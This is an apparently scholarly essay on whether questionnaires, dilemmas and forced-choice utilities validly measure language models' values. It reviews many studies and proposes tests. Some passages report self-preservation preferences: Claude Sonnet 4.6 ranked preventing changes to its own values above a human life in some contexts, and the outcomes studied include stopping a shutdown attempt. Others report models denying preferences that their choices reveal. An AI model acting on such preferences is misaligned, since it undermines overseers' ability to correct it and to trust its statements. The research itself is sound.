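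Scoring can distort the correlations between values when the same survey item counts toward opposed values. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had five language models decide which values each survey item measures. All five assigned a question about the importance of friends to both stimulation and conformity, which are opposites in the circle, so every answer to it moves both scores in the same direction. One shared item among many has little effect, but several could make opposed values correlate positively in any group of respondents.

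### Models that play people with different values

Rozen and colleagues tested whether a model's answers within one session follow the circle. They used GPT-4, Gemini Pro and four open models from the Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families, all of which are now old. For each prompt, they correlated the scores for the 19 narrower values across repeated sessions. They used multidimensional scaling to turn these correlations into a map that places strongly correlated values close together, and rotated each map to match one based on answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. They measured the difference between the two maps as the sum of the squared distances between matching values.

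The basic prompt gave the model no identity. Other prompts assigned it a title and surname, a demographic description, or a short persona that the model had written itself. The "Value Anchor" prompt told it to answer as a person who held a given value, described in words such as "obeying all rules and laws". These are the distances from the human map at a temperature of 0.7:

| Model | Basic | Names | Demographic | Persona | Value Anchor |
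|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

These distances appear to use the standard scale from 0 (identical maps) to 1. On that scale, 19 values scattered at random would be about 0.92 from the human map on average, and would come closer than 0.80 only about one time in 20. GPT-4's map under the basic prompt therefore matched the human map about as well as a random one would. Value anchoring gave the best match overall, though GPT-4's own personas did equally well and the demographic prompt did slightly better for Gemma 2 27B.

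Rozen and colleagues conclude from the basic prompt that we can't treat language models as individuals with coherent priorities. The result doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Repeated runs of an identical prompt differ mainly by chance, so even a model with perfectly stable, well-organised priorities would produce no useful map of its values.

A human-like ranking of the values doesn't guarantee a human-like map either, because the ranking depends on average scores and the map depends on which scores rise and fall together. When Gemini Pro answered under assigned names at a temperature of 0, the correlation between its ranking of the 19 values and the human ranking was above 0.8, but its map was 0.71 away from the human one.

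Value anchoring worked because the models extended the instruction to values it didn't mention. The anchored value got the highest score, its neighbours got similar scores, and values on the opposite side of the circle got the lowest. Averaged over all the anchors, the scores roughly followed a sine wave for every model except Gemma 2 9B. If they followed it exactly, the correlation between any two values would equal the cosine of the angle between them, as in the idealised circle. The sine wave is therefore not separate evidence for the good map.

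The result is still impressive because a model predicted from one short description how such a person would probably rate 18 other values, and the questionnaire's wording only partly overlapped with the description. But, as in other persona studies, the differences between sessions came from the researchers' instructions. The result shows that the models had learned how people's values fit together, but it doesn't show that the questionnaire can separate benevolence from universalism when the model isn't given a persona.

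### A value or the meaning of a word

The same problem is sharper in an earlier study of generated text. In *What does ChatGPT return about human values?*, Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl (2023) asked GPT-3.5-turbo to "elaborate on" questionnaire items, definitions of values, or just the names of values. They ran each prompt five times and counted words from a dictionary that links 1,068 words to Schwartz's ten values, such as "danger" to security.

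The study reports two main scores. The first, which it calls concept validity, is the share of dictionary words in a reply that belong to the value in the prompt. This averaged 0.42 for items, 0.41 for definitions and 0.43 for names, compared with 0.10 if the words were spread evenly over ten values. The second, which it calls discriminant validity, is the share of a value's words that came from prompts about that value, such as the share of all security words that came from security prompts. This averaged 0.43, 0.42 and 0.45, in the same order.

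Fischer and colleagues asked whether ChatGPT would keep to the values in a prompt or drift towards others. These scores suggest that it mostly kept to them, which is useful to know for someone drafting a mission statement. They aren't evidence of discriminant validity in Campbell and Fiske's sense, because the study doesn't compare models that differ in their values.

High scores are especially easy to get when the prompt names a value. Two of the four most common dictionary words in replies to the value names were "security" and "power", which are also value names. A reply about power could therefore score well by repeating the word, even while condemning power, because the dictionary counts words regardless of whether the writer approves. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that their results may reflect associations between words. They also found that they couldn't recover the structure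 of the values by applying the dictionary to the questionnaire items alone. ChatGPT therefore added something to the items' wording, but it may have been only knowledge of related words.

Even the word counts matched the theoretical circle only partly. The researchers compared a map of the counts with the circle, using an index on which 1 means identical and 0.85 is a common minimum. The first dimension scored 0.83 to 0.92, but the second only 0.41 to 0.53. Universalism was close to conformity and security on the map, perhaps because all three topics involve words such as "society".

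Newer work shows that language alone can produce much of the structure. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) reports that embeddings of PVQ-RR items, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent their meaning, recover the value dimensions about as well as human answers do. No one rates the items in this procedure, so a circular map can't by itself be evidence that the respondent has values. A study of models' values should report the map from item embeddings as a baseline and show that the models' answers add something to it.

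*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* examined a model's internal activity instead. For each of the ten values, the researchers identified a direction in that activity that was common to unprompted and instructed expression of the value. Two dimensions captured 72.5% of the variance among these ten directions, and the values fell into Schwartz's broader groups. The parts that differed between unprompted and instructed expression did not form a circle. The researchers interpret the common part as the meaning of the values. If they are right, a model can represent benevolence and achievement as opposites regardless of how much priority it gives either one.

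### Comparing models that nobody has told what to value

A better test is to compare different models without assigning them values. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) offers some evidence by correlating five values it proposes for language models with Schwartz's ten, across models. Models that scored higher on its "Risk-Taking" value also tended to score higher on self-direction (0.60), stimulation (0.58) and hedonism (0.49), and lower on security (−0.78), conformity (−0.72) and tradition (−0.57). Correlations with the other four values were between 0.09 and 0.24. This pattern fits Schwartz's circle of values well, because the circle places self-direction, stimulation and hedonism roughly opposite security, conformity and tradition.

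"Social Responsibility" fit less well. It correlated at 0.65 with benevolence and −0.35 with power, but at about zero with achievement, the value opposite benevolence. Risk-taking is nearly the opposite of security by definition, so a strong negative correlation between them is a fairly easy test to pass. If the same judge scored both sets of values, its associations between them could have strengthened the pattern.

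Model size may matter too. When Han and colleagues tested 44 models with their Value Portrait items, the smaller models in a family gave similar scores to every value, while the larger ones showed clearer priorities. The smaller models might have no strong priorities, or they might not be able to tell what the items are about. In either case, measures seem worse at telling values apart when the sample includes many small models than when it includes only large ones.

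### One component across 45 questionnaires

The strongest evidence that questionnaires mix different attributes comes from Plisiecki and colleagues, who gave models 45 questionnaires, including a survey of Schwartz's values. They presented one item per request and reduced each questionnaire to one score, based on the main factor in its items. The largest component of these scores accounted for 47.1% of their variance, compared with 12.0% for the next largest, and it correlated beyond ±0.50 with 32 of the 45 questionnaires.

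To find out what the component reflected, they also asked the models to answer as a typical human. Disagreement between models fell by about 61%. It fell most on items such as "I seek out pleasure in life", from the Schwartz survey, where the variance between models was almost 16 times as large under the neutral prompt as under the human one. For "I value my creativity and individuality", it was 13 times as large. Apparently only some models were willing to claim pleasure or creativity for themselves. A low hedonism score may therefore mean only that a model avoids saying it feels pleasure.

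Three psychology students also rated 300 items without seeing the models' answers. Items about inner life tended to correlate positively with the component (a standardised coefficient of 0.23 after adjusting for other properties), and socially desirable items negatively (−0.41). Together, the six properties they rated explained only 22.1% of the differences between items, so the interpretation is incomplete.

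A component like this can make two questionnaires appear to agree. Suppose it loads at 0.7 on every score, and so accounts for 49% of the variance, while the value itself loads at 0.4. Suppose also that the true correlation between benevolence and power is −0.60.

| Scores from two questionnaires | With the component | After removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence and benevolence | 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65 | 0.16 ÷ 0.51 = 0.31 |
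| Benevolence and power | 0.49 − (0.16 × 0.60) = 0.39 | −0.096 ÷ 0.51 = −0.19 |

The correlation of 0.65 looks like good convergence, although benevolence accounts for only 16% of the variance. Two opposed values also correlate positively, which hides the conflict between them. Benevolence still passes the second criterion because 0.65 is greater than 0.39, so a researcher who stopped at this criterion would miss both problems.

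The real component doesn't push every score in the same direction, so it can also produce the correlations Schwartz predicts. A model that gives socially desirable answers will rate itself high on benevolence and low on power. These two scores will then correlate negatively, as predicted, even if the model gives neither value any weight. Willingness to claim experiences could likewise raise hedonism and stimulation scores together, making the two values look like neighbours on Schwartz's circle. Centring wouldn't remove these uneven effects. Pairs such as self-direction and security give a fairer test, because neither value is obviously more socially desirable.

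The values survey can also distinguish more than the 47.1% implies. That figure describes differences in questionnaire scores, not in answers to items, and the method deliberately kept only one factor from each questionnaire. The analysis found three factors in the Schwartz survey, and the first accounted for 20.2% of the variance in the items. The answers therefore contained more than one dimension before the researchers combined them. A single score per questionnaire can't show whether those dimensions match Schwartz's values.

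### Correlations that look right for the wrong reason

An older personality study shows that scores can correlate sensibly even when they have no sensible structure. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, gave two questionnaires to 365 people and collected about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models. The HEXACO-60 covers six personality traits, including honesty-humility, and the other questionnaire covers four "dark" traits, such as sadistic cruelty. People who score high on honesty-humility usually score low on the dark traits.

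The human answers to the HEXACO-60 formed seven mostly interpretable factors, roughly as expected, but the answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not. For both models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, which suggests that it reflected the direction of the wording. The analysis couldn't run on GPT-4 Turbo's answers because the model gave some items the same answer every time.

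The correlations between total scores told a different story:

| Correlation of honesty-humility with | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful psychopathy | −0.57 | 0.41 | −0.24 |
| Grandiose entitlement | −0.50 | 0.41 | −0.22 |
| Sadistic cruelty | −0.33 | 0.40 | −0.22 |
| Entitlement rage | −0.37 | 0.41 | −0.23 |

Peereboom and colleagues point out that anyone who saw only these totals would have counted GPT-4's negative correlations as evidence of validity. Within each model's column, the four traits also have nearly the same correlation with honesty, which is strange because they are different traits and their correlations differ in people.

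Differences in temperature between runs could explain why honesty scores correlate negatively with scores on the dark traits. The researchers drew a different temperature, from 0 to 1, for each run. If GPT-4 normally describes itself as very honest and not at all cruel, the more random answers at higher temperatures will lower its honesty scores and raise its scores on all the dark traits. But temperature can't explain the poor factor structure, because repeating the factor analysis at fixed temperatures didn't produce sensible factors either.

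Peereboom and colleagues suggest that these traits may not exist in language models at all. Their design can't show whether this is true because, like Nunes and colleagues, they treated repeated runs of one model as different people. They acknowledge that if a model is more like an individual than a group of people, its runs may not vary enough to reveal any factors.

### Differences between models outside self-report

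Instruments can tell different values apart only if models differ in more than one way. Records of AI agents' behaviour suggest that they do. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed 27,803 runs by 80 models on tasks such as programming, research and conversation. They measured 318 features, including how often an agent states a plan and how often it uses words such as "please". After adjusting for the task and the surrounding software, they kept the 79 features that were stable across runs, consistent across tasks and different between models.

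The features formed six factors. Two concerned actions (planning, and analysing results before acting). The other four concerned language, and the researchers labelled them talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. None of the six is a value. The "responsible" factor, for example, mostly reflects the use of words such as "we", "please" and "thanks", which may only be a polite style.

The six factors may also be less separate than they look. The researchers analysed actions and language separately and used a rotation that forces the factors within each analysis to be uncorrelated, so their results couldn't show how strongly those factors overlap. Newer models scored higher on planning (r = 0.42 with release date) and lower on the responsible (r = −0.68) and energetic (r = −0.53) factors, so some of the differences between models may come from a general change in how developers train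 agents.

The models' self-reported Big Five traits gave almost no information about any of these six working-style factors. The average correlation, ignoring signs, was 0.11. The published significance levels imply about 65 models, and with that many, completely unrelated scores would average about 0.10. Zhao and colleagues expected the "responsible" factor to correlate positively with agreeableness, but the correlation was −0.20. Word counts measure agreeableness only crudely, so this is weak evidence against the questionnaire's agreeableness scale.

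The same method could test values if researchers chose features more clearly connected to values. An agent that finds a mistake affecting a third party can warn that person or finish its own task sooner, and an agent with an unclear instruction can ask permission or try something new. Schwartz's circle predicts that models that more often stop to help will less often put their own success first, and that models that more often ask permission will experiment less.

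## What weak agreement implies about model values

Suppose survey and dilemma scores for benevolence correlate at only 0.20 across 100 models. At least five situations could produce that correlation, and each implies another result that a researcher can check.

| Explanation | What else should happen | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | The order of the models changes when the researcher repeats a test | Lengthen both tests and see whether the correlation rises |
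| A faulty instrument | One instrument disagrees with all the others, which agree among themselves | Train a model to be more benevolent and see which instrument misses the change |
| Different constructs | Each method agrees with similar instruments and predicts a different kind of behaviour | Name those behaviours in advance and measure them |
| Values that hold only within a context | Scores are steady in one context and change in another | Use the same contexts for both methods and see whether agreement rises |
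| No general value | Benevolence in some situations doesn't predict benevolence in others | Train a model on one kind of situation and see whether its choices in others change |

Several of these can be true at once.

### Random error or a faulty instrument

Random error is the easiest explanation for weak agreement to test. If error-free scores would correlate at 0.70, an observed correlation of 0.20 means that both measures have a reliability of about 0.29, because 0.70 × 0.29 is 0.20. Making each test four times as long, with similar items, would raise their reliability to about 0.62 and the correlation to about 0.43. If the correlation stays near 0.20, random error isn't the reason.

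In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B choose between pairs of countries on six traits, such as better "vibes" or higher life expectancy. To compare random variation with a more meaningful change, they tested whether its choices differed significantly when they changed the temperature, the wording, or the deployment context (the task the model was doing while it chose, such as writing a news article).

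| What changed | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |
| Wording | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 (37%) |

Chance alone would make about 5% of the comparisons significant, so temperature had no detectable effect and context had a large one. The comparisons involve preferences about countries, not Schwartz values, but they show that a model's choices can vary a lot for reasons other than noise.

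When two instruments disagree, researchers can't tell which is faulty, so they need at least a third. An even better check is to change the model and retest it. Sühr and colleagues adopt the psychologist Denny Borsboom's definition of validity, in which a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Psychologists can rarely make someone more benevolent and then retest them, but researchers can fine-tune a model on examples of caring behaviour. If its advice and dilemma choices become more benevolent but its survey score doesn't change, the survey is the most likely to be at fault. The training examples shouldn't look like any of the tests, or the model may only learn to pass the test they resemble.

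In a similar experiment, Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to make the same forced choices as a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The original model picked the option with the highest utility 36.6% of the time, and the retrained model 30.0%. They take this as a sign that the model still acted on its utilities. However, the original model already agreed with the assembly on nearly three-quarters of the questions, so its open-ended answers could have barely changed and still matched the new utilities fairly often.

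### Different constructs or different contexts

A survey and a set of dilemmas may agree weakly because the survey is a good measure of how a model describes itself, while the dilemmas are a good measure of what it advises. Freedman and Toni similarly distinguish the dispositions implicit in a model's choices from its explicit answers. If this explanation is right, the survey should predict what the model tells users who ask what it cares about, and the dilemma scores should predict its advice on new problems. A faulty survey would predict neither. Researchers have to name these outcomes in advance, because almost any failed measure can later be redescribed as a good measure of something else.

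One of Mazeika and colleagues' results could be an example of this. When asked directly, models deny ranking one group's lives above another's, but the exchange rates fitted to their choices imply that they do. The denial may be wrong, or it may reflect a rule about what to say. Such a rule might predict the model's public statements better than the exchange rates would. A researcher could have the model draft a plan for distributing medical aid and check whether the plan is more consistent with the denial or the exchange rates.

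Researchers have studied the context explanation more directly. Trhlik and colleagues presented each choice either within one of four writing tasks (a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script) or as a bare question, which they call the neutral context. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoned briefly before choosing. They collected over 1.2 million choices, some about countries and the rest about 50 outcomes involving human lives, money, animals and AI, similar to those Mazeika and colleagues used.

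The outcomes kept roughly the same order in all five contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But 60.8% of them changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and the exchange rates changed even more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that reported preferences and utilities are "context-conditioned measurements" rather than fixed properties of a model.

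Correlations as high as 0.96 are easier to get when the list of outcomes includes both nuclear war and a gift of $100. Among outcomes about human life, the correlation between the two least similar contexts averaged 0.71. The 2.47, however, is the largest of five estimates divided by the smallest, so noise alone would push it above 1.

Context effects of this size also can't explain the weakest agreement between methods. In Hung's study, forced choices and a numerical cost ramp correlated at 0.01. Trhlik and colleagues' study used only forced choices, and even the small group of outcomes about the model itself had an average correlation of 0.94 between contexts. The two studies used different outcomes and models, so the comparison is rough, but changing the method seems to matter much more than changing the writing task.

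A better test would vary the method and the context together. Suppose a researcher gives models a survey and a set of dilemmas about work, then a survey and a set of dilemmas about family. If the work survey correlates at 0.55 with the work dilemmas but at 0.15 with the family dilemmas, models probably have priorities that hold within each context. If both correlations are 0.20, context doesn't explain the weak agreement. Trhlik and colleagues' main experiments used only one method, so they can't show which of these patterns would appear.

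Their study also doesn't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects. A model writing a school essay may pick the answer a teacher would like, even if its preferences haven't changed. The distinction isn't needed to predict the essay, but it matters a great deal for the claim that the model has one set of values at school and another on Reddit.

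### No general value, or several orderings

Weak agreement may also mean that the model has no general priority for benevolence. In that case, its choices about sick colleagues won't predict its choices about lonely neighbours, even with long tests, sound instruments and matching contexts. Training it to help sick colleagues will make it kinder only to them. This explanation is hard to establish because a researcher has to rule out the other four first.

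There is also a possibility between one general value and none. Chawla and colleagues describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts", with several internally consistent orderings that take turns producing its answers. Suppose a model uses each of these orderings a third of the time:

- A over B over C
- B over C over A
- C over A over B

If a model ranks three options in the order A-B-C a third of the time, B-C-A a third of the time, and C-A-B a third of the time, it will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. The combined choices form a cycle even though each ordering is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox in voting in 1785.

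Chawla and colleagues estimated how many orderings each model effectively used in dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. The estimate was 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B, which consistently protected children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. It was 1.93 for the older Gemma 3 12B and 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. So even on one task, only some models behave as if they had a single ordering.

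If a model has several value orderings, agreement between methods could be weak because the survey mostly brings out one ordering and the dilemmas another. A researcher could test this by estimating the orderings separately for each method and checking whether the same ones appear in both.

Finding several orderings doesn't prove that a model has several sets of values, because Chawla and colleagues found them in factual questions too. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of 50 US cities, Denver came third in two of its orderings and 41st in the main one, which reflects confusion about Denver rather than several sets of values. In the moral dilemmas, the same pattern might reflect competing priorities or confusion about what "executive" implies. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that no evidence beyond the model's choices yet confirms the orderings, and that errors shared between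 comparisons could produce patterns that look like them.

### From coherent choices to a value

Mazeika and colleagues make the strongest case that models have values. They made 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, ranging from receiving a coffee mug to stopping an attempt to shut the model down. They call preferences coherent if they are complete (for any two outcomes, the model prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C). In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices predicted 92.0% of its choices in comparisons left out of the fitting, against 50.3% for random answers. They conclude that value systems "emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense".

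A coherent set of preferences is most of what a model needs to have values in the decision-theory sense. It isn't enough for a value in Schwartz's sense, which has to guide choices across many kinds of situation. In the factual tasks, for example, Gemma 4 31B's answers about which city is bigger fit a single ordering. Nobody would conclude from this that it *values* big cities, only that it applies one standard consistently. A model that ranks outcomes by how good most people would consider them is also applying one standard consistently, and it might ignore that standard when it writes code or answers an email.

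Mazeika and colleagues offer evidence beyond the forced choices. They trained linear probes, simple predictors that read a model's internal activity, to estimate the utility of each outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted preferences almost as well as the fitted utilities. This shows that the information is in the model, but a probe could presumably find facts in the same way, such as a city's population. The open-ended questions are better evidence because the model no longer has to answer "A" or "B", and larger models increasingly picked the option with the highest utility. But these answers are still only statements about what the model would do. Larger models' utilities are also more similar to one another, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect comes from overlapping training data.

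Other researchers dispute that model values are coherent. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) found significant incoherence in even the most capable models and no sign that coherence comes with capability. Models were less incoherent when they had time to reason, which suggests that a coherence score partly reflects the test settings.

Chawla and colleagues' evidence against a single ordering depends partly on a stricter rule than the absence of cycles. Under this rule, a model that chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time should choose A over C at least 90% of the time. Choosing A over C only 70% of the time breaks the rule without creating a cycle, so a model can have very few cycles and still fail.

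This rule holds only if every outcome is equally noisy, but Mazeika and colleagues fit a separate variance for each one. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. Their formula predicts that A beats B 99% of the time but beats C only 74% of the time. A single ordering of mean utilities can therefore break the rule if some outcomes are much noisier than others. It can't produce a real cycle, such as the one Chawla and colleagues found in GPT-OSS 20B's choices, so cycles are better evidence against a single utility function.

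### From disagreement to no values

Weak agreement doesn't show that models have no values, either. Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests, but their argument doesn't support that conclusion. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of zero wouldn't mean it had stopped working. Similarly, if human tests don't suit models, their results can't show that a model lacks values.

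They actually make a more careful claim, that nobody can prove language models lack personality and that researchers can only ask whether a human test works the same way for models. They give two reasons why it may not. Test developers calibrated the items on people, so the link between an item and the trait may differ in models (population mismatch). The trait may also be the wrong way to describe a model, because psychologists derived it from the behaviour of people with bodies and social lives (construct mismatch). They want researchers to test for measurement invariance, which means that respondents with the same level of the trait give the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to.

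Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a personality test 100 times. Among people, the trait of open-mindedness explains about 36% of the variance in answers to an item about being inventive. For GPT-4, it explained about 6%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because runs of one model differ mainly by chance. Eighteen of the 60 items had no variance at all. Sühr and colleagues concede that treating a model as a population is disputable. The same check across many models would be more informative. If a values survey failed it, researchers would have reason to distrust the survey, but they still wouldn't know the models' values.

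Anyone who concludes from weak agreement that models have no values also has to explain why people's PVQ profiles and dilemma choices correlated at only 0.41 in Huang and colleagues' study. Few psychologists would say that those people had no values. Chawla and colleagues' human data don't show that individuals are as inconsistent as some models. They needed about 2.6 orderings to describe the human choices in the runaway-car dilemmas, but those choices came from many people, each of whom may have had a single ordering.

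A correlation across models can also be near zero because all the models share the value. Researchers can check for this by looking at average choices as well as correlations.

As a remedy, Sühr and colleagues propose developing constructs and tests specifically for AI. This is sensible but probably not sufficient. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* took roughly this approach to dispositions, and the models' self-reports still correlated with human ratings of their text at only 0.09.

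### A value claim needs a network of predictions

Both steps rely too heavily on a single kind of result. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) proposes a broader standard. The paper is about capabilities such as reasoning, so applying its argument to values extends it.

A nomological network is a set of expected relations between a construct, other constructs and observable behaviour. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in 1955 and held that a construct gets its meaning from its place in the network. Freiesleben prefers this account to Borsboom's definition, which Sühr and colleagues use, because Borsboom requires the attribute to exist and to cause the scores. Freiesleben thinks it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, as opposed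 to behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning, and the same doubt applies to benevolence.

Freiesleben's procedure has four steps. The researcher defines the network, designs tests for its parts, checks whether the scores correlate as the network predicts, and resolves any conflicts. A network for benevolence might predict that a model with high scores will:

- give advice that favours universalism more and achievement less
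- accept a higher cost to help someone
- stop its own task to warn a person affected by a mistake
- become more benevolent on every measure after training on caring examples
- not write longer replies or do better at mathematics

Agreement between a survey and a set of dilemmas would confirm only one link in this network, so weak agreement breaks only that link. If the dilemma scores predict warnings and help that requires sacrifice but the survey scores don't, the researcher still has good evidence for benevolence, but the survey is a bad measure of it.

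When a prediction fails, the test, the network or both may be at fault, and the correlations don't show which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. Freiesleben thinks researchers should usually doubt the test first, because the design of AI benchmarks is still immature. That is reasonable once or twice, but a researcher who always blames the test could defend the claim that a model is benevolent against any evidence.

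Sühr and colleagues suggest a safeguard, also from Meehl, who wanted theories to face "grave danger" of refutation. Predicting that an assistant will rate benevolence above power carries almost no risk, since nearly every assistant does. Predicting which of two similar assistants will interrupt its work to warn a stranger is much riskier, so a correct prediction is stronger evidence for the theory.

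It is also hard to decide where the network should come from. Freiesleben would start with theories of human psychology, because people who hear that a model can reason will understand the word in its human sense. He accepts that researchers may have to revise the network if the relations turn out differently in models. But revising it changes what the word means. If "benevolence" in a language model were unrelated to making sacrifices for others, a company that advertised its chatbot as benevolent would be misleading its customers, even if the chatbot scored very well on surveys.

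Freiesleben admits that correctly predicting a network of correlations doesn't prove that anything inside the model causes them. But he argues that if there is such a cause, it should produce those correlations, so finding them is necessary to show that the cause exists.

### When strong agreement misleads

Strong agreement can also be misleading. Sühr and colleagues give the example of developers who point out that their new intelligence benchmark correlates with older ones. The correlation might show only that all the benchmarks reflect the amount of computing power used in training. Scores for values can have a common cause too. For example, a shared idea of a good assistant may have raised the agreement between self-reported responsiveness and LLM judges' ratings.

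Suppose that the amount of assistant training a model has received correlates at 0.70 with both its survey score and its judge-rated advice score for benevolence. The two scores will then correlate at 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 even if they have nothing else in common. If the observed correlation is 0.55, the part that remains after controlling for training is:

(0.55 − 0.49) ÷ (1 − 0.49) = 0.12

A researcher who saw only the 0.55 would be much too confident. But the 0.12 could be too low, because assistant training may be what makes models benevolent, and controlling for it would then remove the value along with the bias. A measure that doesn't share the suspected bias is more useful than a statistical correction. For benevolence, people could rate the advice, or the researcher could record whether the model gives something up to help someone.

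### What a report can claim

A report can match each claim to the evidence behind it:

| Claim | Evidence needed | What a developer or auditor may infer |
|---|---|---|
| The model rated benevolence at 5.4 | One run, with the prompt and settings | What the model answered that time |
| On this survey, the model ranks benevolence above power | Repeated runs, several wordings and a reversed scale | The same survey will probably give the same result |
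| When it gives advice, the model favours benevolence over achievement | Several advice instruments, in the contexts where people use the model | Its advice in those contexts will probably show the same priority |
| The model prioritises benevolence | Agreement between unlike methods and contexts, and correct predictions of behaviour | It will probably favour benevolence in new situations of similar kinds |

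The first three claims are about a model combined with an instrument, a method or a context, and only the fourth is about the model itself. Most published results on language models' values support the second claim, but authors often state the fourth. They can easily fix this by changing "GPT-4o values X over Y" to "GPT-4o chose X over Y in forced choices with no surrounding task".

Trhlik and colleagues recommend reporting every model-level claim with the contexts that produced it, including the neutral one. The neutral context, which is just the bare question, doesn't provide a baseline. In the country comparisons, all five models shifted from their own averages towards the Global North in the neutral context and towards the Global South in the video scripts. An audit that used only the bare question would therefore have measured every model near the northern end of its range, even the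 Claude, Qwen and Mistral models, which favoured the South on subjective traits.

An auditor can report a problem after finding it with one instrument, but needs a range of methods and contexts before reporting that it is absent. In the school-essay context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. In video scripts it did so for two regions, and in the other three contexts, including the neutral one, for none. The essays are enough to show that the model sometimes expresses this preference, which an auditor who tested only the neutral context would have missed.

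Comparisons between models need particular caution. Hung found that 87.6% of the repeatable differences between models' preferences changed with the instrument, so a ranking of chatbots by benevolence from a single survey mostly reflects the choice of survey. A developer can still use one survey to compare successive versions of a model, because a sudden change in the score is worth investigating with other methods. But if the developer trains the model on the survey, the score will improve whether or not the model's advice does, and only a measure that wasn't used in training can show whether the advice has improved.
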